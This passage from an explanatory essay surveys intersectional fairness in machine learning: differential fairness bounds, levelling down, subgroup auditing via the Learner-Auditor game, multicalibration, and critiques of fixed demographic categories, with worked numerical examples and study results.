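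A more basic dispute is whether groups should receive the favourable decision at similar rates. Critics of statistical parity say that a fair rule should reflect differences in qualification or risk, even if this leaves groups with unequal rates. Foulds and colleagues reply that such differences often result from poverty, racism and other disadvantages, and that parity is the right target if potential does not differ much between groups. This is a claim about society that their mathematics does not establish. Morina and colleagues avoid relying on it by applying the same ratio bound to true positive rates and false positive rates, which gives a crossed and approximate form of equalized odds. Qualified Black women are then compared only with other qualified people. The bound still carries over to coarser groups, by the same averaging argument.

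### Enforcing the bound, and what it costs

Measuring $\varepsilon$ is easier than reducing it. Foulds and colleagues trained a classifier with a penalty for letting $\varepsilon$ exceed the four-fifths level and compared it with an ordinary classifier. They used the COMPAS data on reoffending and the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from 1994 US census records who earns more than $50,000.

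| | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty | Largest ratio, ordinary | Largest ratio, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 83.9% | 82.3% | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| COMPAS | 70.0% | 68.4% | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points in both cases, but neither classifier got near the target ratio of 1.25. This is partly because the penalty applied to predicted probabilities, which are smooth and therefore easy to train on, while the ratios in the table are for yes-or-no decisions. On the Adult data, the ratio of average predicted probabilities fell to about 1.5. More recent training methods also use smooth substitutes. Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025), in *APFEx*, treat accuracy and crossed fairness as competing goals and switch between several ways of improving both. They acknowledge earlier findings that a model can satisfy a smooth substitute and still violate the real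 condition.

Morina and colleagues instead adjust the decisions of a finished model. They give each intersectional group its own score threshold and, if necessary, reverse some decisions at random. On the Adult data, with groups defined by age, gender and race, the original model had $\varepsilon \approx 8.14$ for false positive rates. They cut the largest permitted ratio between groups' rates by a factor of 400, and the share of people misclassified barely changed from 14.2%. Without random reversals, it rose to 15.4%. Even after the cut, one group's false positive rate could still be 8.6 times another's. US employers could not simply copy the method, because Title VII prohibits different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

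In January 2026, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, put the constraint on yes-or-no decisions directly into training. Mixed-integer optimisation is a family of methods for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, here a 0 or 1 for each person's decision. Given enough time, it finds the best possible solution and proves that nothing better exists. Their program minimises the sum of the false positive rate and the false negative rate, so that errors on a rare outcome count as much as errors on a common one. It does so subject to a cap for every subgroup $S$:

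$$\Pr(S, Y=0) \cdot \left| \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S, Y=0) \right| \le \gamma$$

The part between the bars is the gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate. The program multiplies this gap by the share of the population who belong to the subgroup and lack the property. This condition differs from differential fairness. The researchers chose it because it is less sensitive to noise in small groups and because, unlike a ratio, they could write it as a linear constraint.

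The subgroups are all combinations of recorded attributes, and one task had 56 million. The program therefore starts with no fairness constraints and adds them as needed, and it never needed more than 47. Whenever it finds a promising classifier, it searches for a subgroup that violates the cap and adds a constraint for that subgroup.

Němeček and colleagues tested this on five prediction tasks from the 2018 census survey of California, including income, employment and public health coverage. They trained simple linear classifiers on 10,000 people at a time, with a four-hour limit for each classifier. They describe the loss of accuracy as modest, and negligible on some tasks. On the training data, the classifiers kept almost exactly to the cap, but on new data they sometimes exceeded it, mostly by less than half the cap.

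This achievement is smaller than it sounds. The method has the strongest guarantee, but it weights gaps by group size, so it protects the smallest intersectional groups least. The cap was $\gamma = 0.01$ on four of the tasks. If the members of a subgroup who lack the property make up 5% of the population, their false positive rate can differ from the average by up to 20 percentage points. If they make up less than 1%, no gap can violate the cap. Most of the 56 million subgroups must be that small, which probably helps explain why so few constraints were enough. Foulds and colleagues had criticised this kind of weighting with a toy example in which a majority gets the favourable decision 80% of the time and a minority 10%. The minority's size-weighted gap is 0.175 if it is half the population and 0.007 if it is 1%, though its members are treated equally badly in both cases.

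### Levelling down

The hypothetical employer could reach $\varepsilon = 0$ by hiring 28% of every group. Black women would gain nothing, and 56 people from other groups would no longer be hired. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and any measure based only on differences between groups permits it. Morina and colleagues note that if the bound is very strict and random reversals are not allowed, the only rules that satisfy it may be to accept everyone or reject everyone.

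Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) compare two example models in *Fair Without Leveling Down*. One correctly identifies 50% of qualified people in its worst-served group and 60% in its best-served group. The other identifies 65% and 95%. Both of the second model's rates are higher, but the first counts as fairer because its $\varepsilon$ is 0.18, against 0.38 for the second. They also tested several popular methods for training fair models, and none consistently improved on ordinary training once levelling down was taken into account. Some reduced the gaps by making the best-served group worse off, and some made both the best-served and worst-served groups worse off.

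This can happen with a single attribute too, but crossing attributes makes it harder to notice. With dozens of groups, the best-served and worst-served groups may each contain few people, so a model can get much worse for both while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

Their remedy is a measure that mixes the gap with the absolute position of the worst-served group. If $w$ is the rate of correct decisions in the worst-served group and $b$ the rate in the best-served, it is

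$$\alpha(1-w) + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{1-b}{1-w}\right)$$

where lower is fairer and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. (The leading 1 in the second bracket is needed to reproduce the results that the paper reports for its example.) At $\alpha = 1$, only the worst-served group matters. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.75$ when errors cost some groups more than others. Yet in their own example, the model that is better for both groups only comes out ahead when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.81. At 0.75 it scores 0.48 against 0.42, so the measure still favours levelling down.

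*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) rejects levelling down more firmly. It argues that developers level down because it is mathematically convenient, and that no legal or ethical principle requires it. It recommends that they instead improve results for the groups that do worst, while accepting that this can be expensive, may require new data and is sometimes impossible.

The objection is strongest for things like medical diagnosis, where better results for one group need not take anything from another. With a fixed number of jobs, the posts that some groups lose go to others. If the employer has 168 posts to fill, equal rates mean hiring 42% of each group, so Black men and white women lose 8 posts each, while Black women gain 14 and white men gain 2.

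Someone who cares only about the worst-off group must still choose how to divide people into groups, as the planner with the training programmes had to when using the minimum rate. Black applicants are the worst-off group by race and women are the worst-off by gender, and the employer could raise both groups' hiring rates by hiring more Black men and white women but no more Black women. When race is crossed with gender, Black women are the worst-off group, and the employer can raise the lowest rate only by hiring more of them.

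## The case for testing very many overlapping subgroups

Checking groups defined by both race and gender exposes an employer who turns away Black women. It can still miss one who turns away only older Black women, and adding age can still miss one who turns away only older Black women with disabilities. Some computer scientists conclude that no short list of groups is reliable. They would instead specify a class of rules for describing groups, such as every combination of the recorded attributes, and require fairness for every group those rules describe.

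### Fairness gerrymandering

In the standard example, from Kearns and colleagues, a population is half Black and half white, and each race is half men and half women. A classifier accepts exactly the Black men and the white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies statistical parity exactly by race and by gender, yet a person's race and gender together determine the decision. If being qualified has nothing to do with race or gender, the error rates are also equal across races and across genders. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering* and point out that it can happen unintentionally.

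The crossed partition detects the disparity in this classifier, but crossing only two attributes at a time would miss a similar rule based on three. Suppose the population also splits evenly into young and old, independently of race and gender, and a classifier accepts people who have zero or two of three traits: being Black, being a woman and being old. It accepts exactly half of every group defined by two of the attributes, such as Black women or old men. Crossing all three attributes produces eight groups, and the classifier accepts everyone in four of them and no one in the other four.

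Foulds and colleagues proved that a bound on the fully crossed groups also covers the coarser ones, but crossing every attribute can produce more groups than a dataset can fill. The number of groups doubles with each two-category attribute, so eighteen such attributes give 262,144 fully crossed groups. With the 1,994 records in the dataset that Kearns and colleagues used, most of those groups would be empty. Overlapping groups that fix only two or three of the attributes may still be large enough to measure.

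A tester also cannot demand fairness for every conceivable subgroup, because the people an imperfect classifier misjudges are themselves a subgroup, and the classifier is wrong about all of them. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness only for groups that a fixed class of rules can describe using the protected attributes. One such class is *conjunctions*, such as "Black and female and over 60". Another is *linear threshold rules*, which give each attribute a weight and include everyone whose weighted total passes a cutoff.

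### Weighting a violation by the group's size

For statistical parity, their condition is

$$\Pr(G) \cdot \left| \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1) \right| \le \gamma \quad \text{for every group } G \text{ in the class}$$

A group's violation is the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the group's share of the population. Němeček and colleagues later capped the version for false positive rates in their classifiers. Both versions give the smallest groups the least protection.

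In the gerrymandering example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so their violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The hypothetical employer from the earlier sections hires 42% of applicants overall and 28% of Black women, which gives a violation of 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035. For all Black applicants, and for all women, the violation is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015. With $\gamma = 0.025$, the employer would pass the tests by race and by gender but fail the test for Black women.

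### Why auditing is a learning problem

An auditor with ten groups can compute the acceptance rate of each. But eighteen two-category attributes allow about 387 million conjunctions, and there are infinitely many linear threshold rules, so the auditor needs a way to find the worst group without checking every one. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a well-studied problem in machine learning.

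1. The auditor records each person's protected attributes and the classifier's decision. The auditor doesn't need the other data that the classifier uses, and need not even know that they exist. This matters if a lender relies on purchased consumer data that it keeps secret.
2. The auditor now tries to predict the decision from the protected attributes. Blind guessing is right half the time.
3. Suppose some group has a violation of $v$ because the classifier rejects too many of its members. If the auditor predicts "rejected" for the members and "accepted" for everyone else, the prediction is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2v$. In the gerrymandering example, predicting rejection for Black women alone is right about everyone except white men, which is 75% of people, and $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2 \times 0.125 = 0.75$.
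4. The argument also runs backwards. If a rule in the class predicts the decisions with accuracy $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2v$, then the people it picks out are a group with a violation of $v$.

(The published proof uses a looser bound in step 3, but the relation is exact when the acceptance rate is one half.)

So the worst-treated or best-treated group is the one whose description best predicts the decision. Learning theorists call the task of finding such a description *agnostic learning*. The learner must find a rule that predicts about as well as the best rule in a given class, without assuming that any rule in the class is correct. In the *weak* version, if some rule in the class beats guessing by a given margin, the learner only has to beat guessing by a smaller margin.

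Accuracy is a poor guide when the acceptance rate is far from one half. If a classifier accepts 90% of people, predicting "accepted" for everyone is right 90% of the time but doesn't identify any group that is treated differently. The auditor can instead give every accepted person +0.1 points and every rejected person −0.9, so that the whole population sums to zero. The auditor then looks for the group whose total is furthest from zero. The violation is that total divided by the size of the population.

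Auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, so it is also intractable in the worst case, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, even for classes as simple as conjunctions and linear threshold rules. No fast method can be sure of finding a violation whenever one exists. An auditor can prove that a group is badly treated by reporting its acceptance rate, but failing to find such a group doesn't prove that there are none.

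This problem is often easier in practice. Methods such as logistic regression and boosting also lack worst-case guarantees, yet people use them successfully. The equivalence holds for each dataset, so if one of these methods can predict a classifier's decisions from the protected attributes in a dataset, it can also find an unfairly treated group there.

### The Learner and Auditor game

Repairing a classifier is harder than auditing it, because a change that helps one group may harm another that overlaps with it. Kearns and colleagues turned the repair into a game between two algorithms. The Learner chooses a classifier, and the Auditor names a group or declines to name one. If the Auditor names a group, the score is

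$$\text{error rate} + C \times (\text{violation of the named group} - \gamma)$$

where $C$ sets the size of the penalty. If it names no group, the score is just the error rate. The Learner wants a low score and the Auditor a high one. In the version that the researchers ran, each round goes as follows.

1. The Learner trains a classifier to do well against the average of the Auditor's past choices. It does this by attaching a cost to each possible decision about each person. If a named group has too many false positives, for example, accepting a member who lacks the property becomes more expensive.
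2. The Auditor treats all the classifiers so far as a single classifier that picks one of them at random for each decision, and searches for the group with the largest violation. It names that group if the violation exceeds $\gamma$.

The final product is the random mixture of classifiers. Both steps are ordinary learning problems with unusual penalties, so standard software can approximate them. A solution always exists, because a classifier that rejects everyone satisfies every constraint (the most extreme form of levelling down). The Learner avoids that solution when it can, because rejecting everyone usually produces many errors.

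When neither player can improve its score, the mixture has the lowest error that the constraints allow, and no group's violation exceeds $\gamma$ by more than $1/C$. This fairness guarantee was too loose to be of much use in the experiments. The researchers set $C = 10$, which allows an excess of 0.1, about four times the violation of a classifier they trained with no fairness constraint. They also used a simpler version of the game instead of the one with a proven bound on the number of rounds. For 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that bound is roughly 100 million rounds. The simpler version has a guarantee only in the limit, so the fairness of its classifiers has to be measured.

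### Tests on real data

Their first test used the Communities and Crime dataset, which has figures from the 1990s for 1,994 US communities. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, so always predicting "no" gives an error rate of 0.30. The Learner could use all 122 features, while the Auditor could use 18 protected ones, including the percentage of residents of each race, incomes by race, the racial make-up of the police force and the share of residents who spoke little English. Both used linear threshold rules.

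Most runs settled within 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. By varying $\gamma$, the researchers obtained a range of classifiers, from one with an error rate of about 0.12 and a worst violation of 0.025 to one with an error rate of about 0.21 and no violation that the Auditor could find. Eliminating the violations therefore halved the classifier's advantage in accuracy over always saying "no".

The first reductions in unfairness add less error. On the same data, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, cut the worst violation from 0.026 to under 0.005 while the error rate rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a group whose members without the predicted property make up 10% of the population, this is equivalent to cutting a gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

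In the follow-up study, the researchers also tested whether training for subgroup fairness is necessary, since a classifier that is fair on each attribute separately might also be fair on the subgroups. They trained classifiers for each kind of fairness on four datasets and ran the subgroup audit on all of them.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Was fairness on single attributes enough? |
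| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | No |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 2,053 | 4 | Nearly |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | No |
| Student (course performance) | 396 | 5 | No |

On three of the datasets, training for fairness on single attributes left much more subgroup unfairness than the game did. On the Student data, the game removed all the unfairness the Auditor could detect and added about 2 points of error. Training for single attributes added over 3 points and never got the worst violation below 0.002. That violation is already small, so the Student result matters less than the one for Communities and Crime. Single attributes were enough on Law School, but its small number of protected attributes doesn't seem to be the reason, since Adult has even fewer and showed a large gap.

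On the Adult dataset, the game had still not converged after about 180,000 rounds, though it produced useful classifiers along the way. And since the Auditor is a heuristic, it could miss a group with a large violation and make an unfair classifier look fair. Kearns and colleagues checked for this on Communities and Crime by cutting the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and Black residents, and computing the violation for each of 400 groups directly. For the first classifier, 61% of the groups had violations above 0.02. Somewhat surprisingly, its false positives fell mainly on communities with many white residents. By round 7 they fell mainly on communities with many Black residents, and by round 13 the bias had switched back. The swings then shrank, and after 1,301 rounds no group's violation exceeded 0.0028.

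This is reassuring about the Auditor, at least with two attributes, where the search is easiest. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured everything on the training records, so the results do not show how fair the classifiers would be to new cases.

### Multicalibration

The classifiers in these experiments became less accurate when they were made fairer, because the fairness condition requires equal rates even when groups differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who developed a similar idea independently, instead require correct predictions for every group. Their example is a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance for each of ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city, yet the forecast chance of rain on sunny days was 80% in the first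 city and only 20% in the second. A rule that required equal treatment of sunny days would make the forecasts worse. Similarly, Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so an accurate genetic test may give them more false alarms without treating them unfairly.

Their condition, *multicalibration*, has a tolerance $\alpha$. A score $S$ is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on a subgroup class if, for every group $G$ in the class, one can set aside at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the members so that the remaining members $G'$ satisfy

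$$\left| \Pr(Y=1 \mid S=p,\, G') - p \right| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every score } p \text{ that occurs in } G'$$

For example, in a group of 1,000 people with $\alpha = 0.05$, at least 950 must have trustworthy scores. Among those 950, between 65% and 75% of the people with a score of 0.7 should have the property.

The algorithm for achieving this is simple.

1. Start with any score, such as ½ for everyone.
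2. Take a group in the class and sort its members into narrow bands by their current score, ignoring bands with very few people.
3. If the average score in a band differs from the share of people in it who have the property by more than the tolerance, shift every score in the band by the difference.
4. Stop when no band in any group needs a correction.

An invented example shows how the corrections interact. A lender estimates that each of 400 people has a 60% chance of repaying. There are 100 people from each combination of race and gender. The class contains five groups: Black people, white people, men, women, and Black women. The table shows the scores, in per cent, after each correction.

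| | True rate | Start | Black women corrected | Black people corrected | Men corrected | Women corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black men | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Black women | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| White men | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| White women | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Total squared error | | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

At the start, the scores are calibrated by race and by gender, and Black women are the only group in the class whose score is wrong on average. Lowering their score leaves Black men as the only Black people with a score of 60. Since 80% of them repay, the scores are no longer calibrated for Black people. Correcting that upsets the calibration for men, and so on. After four corrections, every score is right, even for Black men, white men and white women, which are not groups in the class.

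One might worry that the corrections could go round in circles, since each one can spoil another group's calibration. The last row of the table shows why they can't. Suppose a band contains $n$ people whose scores are off by $\delta$ on average. Write $p_i$ for person $i$'s true probability and $s_i$ for the current score, so that $\sum (p_i - s_i) = n\delta$. Shifting every score by $\delta$ lowers the total squared error by

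$$\sum (p_i - s_i)^2 - \sum (p_i - s_i - \delta)^2 = 2\delta \cdot n\delta - n\delta^2 = n\delta^2$$

The algorithm ignores small bands and small discrepancies, so each correction removes at least a fixed amount of squared error. The total error cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end. For instance, suppose the tolerance and the band width are both 0.1 and every group contains at least 5% of the population. If the algorithm could measure every rate exactly, it would need at most 50,000 corrections, whether the class contained a thousand groups or a billion.

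When data are limited, an algorithm that keeps consulting the same records may start to correct chance patterns, because the bands depend on earlier corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with techniques from differential privacy. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) reports that multicalibration also needs more data than ordinary calibration, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples rather than $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$.

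The number of corrections may not depend on the number of groups, but each correction still requires finding a group that needs it. Like the audit in the previous approach, this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, so it is just as hard in the worst case. An outside auditor may have a harder job than the developer, since *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating how far a given predictor is from multicalibration can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated one.

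Multicalibration is attractive mainly because it barely reduces accuracy. A developer can take the most accurate model available and correct it afterwards, and if the corrections change the scores a lot, the scores become more accurate. The drawback is that multicalibration doesn't correct for injustice reflected in the data. If members of a group repay less often because employers have underpaid them, multicalibrated scores will still rate them as worse risks. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that some situations call for equal error rates or preferential treatment instead. Their method addresses the narrower problem of developers who make careless predictions about a group because it is small or unprofitable.

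### When ordinary training is enough

Standard training is also designed to reduce prediction error, so it may produce multicalibrated models on its own. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, proved that this is nearly true in an idealised setting. Suppose a neural network with $n$ nodes has the lowest possible squared error for its size, but its predictions are badly miscalibrated for a group that a small network with $k$ nodes can identify. Attaching the small network as a correction gives a network with $n + k + 2$ nodes and a noticeably lower error. But squared error lies between 0 and 1, so adding $k + 2$ nodes can lower it noticeably at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, the best network cannot be badly miscalibrated for any group that a network with $k$ nodes can identify.

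For groups that a 100-node network can identify, the theorem guarantees a multicalibration error of at most 0.1 for all but 10,200 possible network sizes. Modern networks are so large that a given one is unlikely to be one of these exceptions. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the best network of each size, which real training may not find. Błasiok and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that optimising a neural network automatically makes it fair. The result also fails for some simpler models, such as logistic regression, where the model with the lowest error need not even be calibrated on the population as a whole.

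*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) tested correction algorithms on real data in more than 45,000 runs, measuring the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. On tables of data about people, such as census or credit records, corrections brought no significant improvement for simple neural networks, and little for other models that were already well calibrated overall. With medical survey data, the original multicalibration algorithm made a neural network slightly worse: the worst group's error rose from 0.086 to 0.104 and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%. This is partly because the algorithm needs fresh data, which the developer must hold back from training. US mortgage data were an exception, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07.

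Corrections helped more with images and text, where they reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases. The largest drop, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a model applied to tissue images. But a developer can sometimes get the same benefit without using groups. Isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts scores to match observed outcomes across the whole population, reduced the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.032 for a language model that rated online comments, while the multicalibration algorithms reduced it only to 0.043.

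Hansen and colleagues used between 10 and 20 groups per dataset, most of them large and familiar, so these results do not show that ordinary training is fair to very many groups. That number and type of group is realistic for a company, but it is much closer to the short lists that this approach was supposed to replace.

Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, came to a less favourable conclusion about ordinary training. They used about 50 groups on each of three census tasks and smaller sets of groups on three image and text tasks. Their correction is itself a standard training run. It uses small decision trees to adjust the original score, based only on that score and the person's group memberships. The table gives the worst group's calibration error for four of the six tasks. The middle column is for a simpler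 correction that only corrects each group's average prediction.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group averages corrected | Tree correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Toxic comments | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| Travel time to work | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On the census tasks, Jin and colleagues started from linear models, which had more room for improvement than Hansen's neural networks, and correcting the group averages produced nearly all of the gain. Full multicalibration made a clear difference on images and text, as it had for Hansen and colleagues. The travel-time result also depends on the measure. When Jin and colleagues weighted each group's error by the group's size, the ordinary model did about as well as the corrected ones, but without the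 weighting, the tree correction more than halved the worst group's error.

Corrections probably help most when the training labels are poor. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports that models trained on incomplete or indirect labels start out less well calibrated and gain more from correction.

### Choosing the attributes and the rules

A subgroup class may contain millions of groups, but a person still has to choose the class. An artificial classifier might use ten independent traits, each of which half the population has, and accept anyone with an even number of them. Any group defined by a conjunction of nine or fewer traits has an acceptance rate of exactly 50%. The classifier accepts everyone or no one in a group defined by all ten, but that group is so small that its violation is only 0.0005. An auditor who searches the conjunctions with $\gamma = 0.005$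 would pass this classifier. If the class also contained the rule "has an even number of these traits", the auditor would find a violation of 0.25, the largest possible.

Auditors are unlikely to include that rule, and there are good reasons to keep the class of groups simple. People can understand and argue about a group such as "Black women over 60". It is much harder to say what unites the communities whose weighted sum of 18 racial statistics exceeds a cutoff, or why they deserve protection. A richer class also takes more data to test, and at the extreme it again includes the group of everyone the classifier misjudged.

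Researchers also choose which attributes define the groups. In the Communities and Crime experiment, Kearns and colleagues protected racial characteristics and a few related ones, and acknowledged that one could argue for protecting others, such as gender. Their Auditor could search infinitely many groups, but none defined by gender. Hansen and colleagues chose attributes that they thought practitioners would regard as sensitive. For a set of Amazon product reviews, they grouped the reviews by whether they contained words such as "book", "food" or "tech". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would allow groups unrelated to sensitive attributes, which avoids singling out races or genders for special treatment, but their groups still depend on what somebody decided to record.

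Facebook's rules on hate speech show how the choice of protected attributes can change which groups are protected. As Kearns and colleagues describe them, citing a 2017 ProPublica investigation, the rules protected any group defined by a combination of protected attributes. Race and sex were protected attributes but age was not, so the rules protected white men but not Black children.

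## The case against resting fairness on any fixed set of groups

If Facebook had added age to its list, its rules would have protected Black children but still left other groups unprotected. Some critics think every list leaves some groups out and that fairness should not rest on one at all, though they disagree about what should replace the list.

### Categories and systems of oppression

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) identifies three problems with the view that an algorithm is fair if every group defined by a combination of protected attributes gets some outcome at the same rate.

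One objection is that defining fairness by categories of people overlooks racism and sexism as systems. Suppose face recognition software makes most of its errors on Black women because its training photographs include few of them. Kong asks why there were so few. The low-paid online workers who collect such photographs may think of white men when asked for human faces, and they risk losing the work if they question instructions. Technology companies employ few Black women as developers, and few people who have studied racist and sexist stereotypes. None of this requires anyone to intend harm, and equalising the error rates does not change these conditions.

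Another problem is deciding where to stop splitting groups. In Kong's example, a company trains a hiring algorithm on 25 years of applications, and the algorithm learns to prefer white men to Asian women. Comparing groups by race and gender would expose this. But suppose it also learns to prefer Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees to Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. If the second group needs protection too, the splitting has no obvious end until every group is a single person.

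If the tester stops earlier, critics can call the stopping point arbitrary. Kearns and colleagues would stop at groups large enough to measure, but Kong replies that a group may be scarce in the data because of the oppression that the test should detect. Other groups are missing from the data altogether. US airport staff set body scanners to "male" or "female" for each passenger, and the design researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, describes setting off an alarm either way. An auditor comparing the scanner's recorded groups could not find this problem, because "nonbinary" is not one of them.

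The last problem is that equal rates may not be fair. Suppose a philosophy graduate programme admits a third of each group of applicants, taking 10 of 30 white men and 1 of 3 Black women. Kong cites a 2016 estimate that only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy PhD in the US. Equal admission rates would preserve that imbalance, so Kong would consider admitting two or all three of the women. Some harms also have little to do with rates. When the scholar Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls", most results were pornographic.

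Kong calls removing bias from an existing algorithm *weak fairness* and proposes *strong fairness*, which means using algorithms to challenge oppression. For example, developers could redesign a tool that predicts reoffending so that it helps people avoid poverty, violence and addiction instead of keeping them in prison longer. They would work with defendants, prisoners, social workers and judges. Kong offers questions to guide such projects but no single method.

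This is a good argument against stopping at parity, but strong fairness needs group comparisons too. Without error rates by race and gender, nobody would know that the face recognition software fails Black women. The case for admitting more Black women to philosophy also starts with a count of Black women. Kong partly accepts both points, calling parity across subgroups a step forward and asking researchers to connect categories to power rather than abandon them.

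Endless splitting is also a serious problem only in the abstract, as Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, because the purpose of a test narrows the list of groups. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, Wang would look at gender, race, age and learning ability, and would probably leave out marital status. Kong could answer that experts also overlooked nonbinary passengers, but that shows that a list must stay open to revision, not that every list is arbitrary.

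### Categories that change

The COMPAS dispute was about Black and white defendants, but it is unclear how they were assigned those labels. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that a ProPublica journalist who worked on the analysis said he did not know how Broward County had classified people. The county's records treated "Hispanic" as a race, whereas the US census treats it as an ethnicity. Police records elsewhere may rely on what people say about themselves or on an officer's impression, and a person's recorded race can change between records in the same jurisdiction.

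Official categories change too. The US census largely relied on interviewers to identify people's race until 1960, when it began asking people to identify themselves. A 1977 federal directive set out five groups. A 1997 revision separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, made "Hispanic" an ethnicity and let people choose several races.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that race is several variables, and that the right one to use depends on the question. The table shows part of a scheme they adapted from the sociologist Wendy Roth.

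| What "race" means | How researchers measure it | What it helps to study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The identity a person feels | Open question | Voting, social networks |
| The box a person ticks | Form with fixed options | Population change, disease rates |
| What others see | Interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, segregation |
| What a person thinks others see | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |

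Using the wrong measure of race can hide a disparity. Suppose employers accept 40% of the applicants they see as Black and 60% of those they see as white, and the two groups are the same size. If the tester's records misclassify a random tenth of each group as the other, the measured rates are 42% and 58%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Non-random errors can also widen a gap. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Saperstein and Penner suggesting that unemployment or prison can change the race people report. Part of a measured racial gap in unemployment could then come from people changing category after losing their jobs.

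Hanna and colleagues want testers to keep using race. They reject a proposal by Benthall and Haynes to replace it with "race-like" categories that an algorithm infers from patterns such as residential segregation. They argue that race affects people's lives even though societies invented it, and that people would interpret the new categories as race anyway. They ask researchers to explain where their categories come from, to collect several measures if possible, and to study racism as well as race. This seems the right response to the instability of racial categories, because an employer can reject people who look Black without having a coherent theory of race.

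### An impossibility result for ambiguous groups

Even with perfect records, someone has to decide whether South Asians and East Asians are one group or two. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, studied programs that turn blurred photographs into sharp ones. One such program, PULSE, had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. A natural fairness condition is that every group's faces come out as faces of that group at the same rate:

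$$\Pr(\hat{x} \in G_j \mid x \in G_j) = \Pr(\hat{x} \in G_k \mid x \in G_k) \quad \text{for all groups } G_j, G_k$$

Here $x$ is the true face and $\hat{x}$ is the face the program produces. Jalal and colleagues proved that if blurred photographs do not always reveal whether a face is South Asian or East Asian, no program can satisfy this condition both when the groups are white and Asian and when they are white, South Asian and East Asian. They also proved that only a program that makes no mistakes can satisfy it for every possible collection of groups.

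In an invented example, a program identifies the racial group correctly for 80% of white faces, 80% of South Asian faces and 80% of East Asian faces, so it is fair across the three groups. Half of its errors on Asian faces mistake South Asians for East Asians or the reverse. If Asians are treated as one group, those answers become correct, so accuracy rises to 90% for Asian faces but stays at 80% for white faces, and the program is no longer fair. Foulds and colleagues use an averaging argument to show that fairness across crossed groups carries over to coarser ones, but it does not apply here because the choice of groups also determines what counts as an error.

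Jalal and colleagues propose a different condition that needs no list of groups. It requires the program to draw a face at random from all those that could have produced the blurred photograph, in proportion to their probability. If two-thirds of the people who would look like this when blurred are white, the program produces a white face two-thirds of the time. A program that always picks the most likely group would produce a white face every time. Random drawing gives any group its correct share of the results, however the groups are defined.

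But a correct share overall can still mean a much higher error rate for a minority. Suppose that 80 users are white and 20 are Black, and that the program depicts 10 of the Black users as white. With random drawing, it will also depict about 10 white users as Black. The totals stay about right, but the errors affect half of the Black users and only an eighth of the white users. The method also suits images better than most decisions, because a user who dislikes a picture can run the program again, while a defendant cannot ask for a new sentence to be drawn at random.

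### Methods that do not transfer

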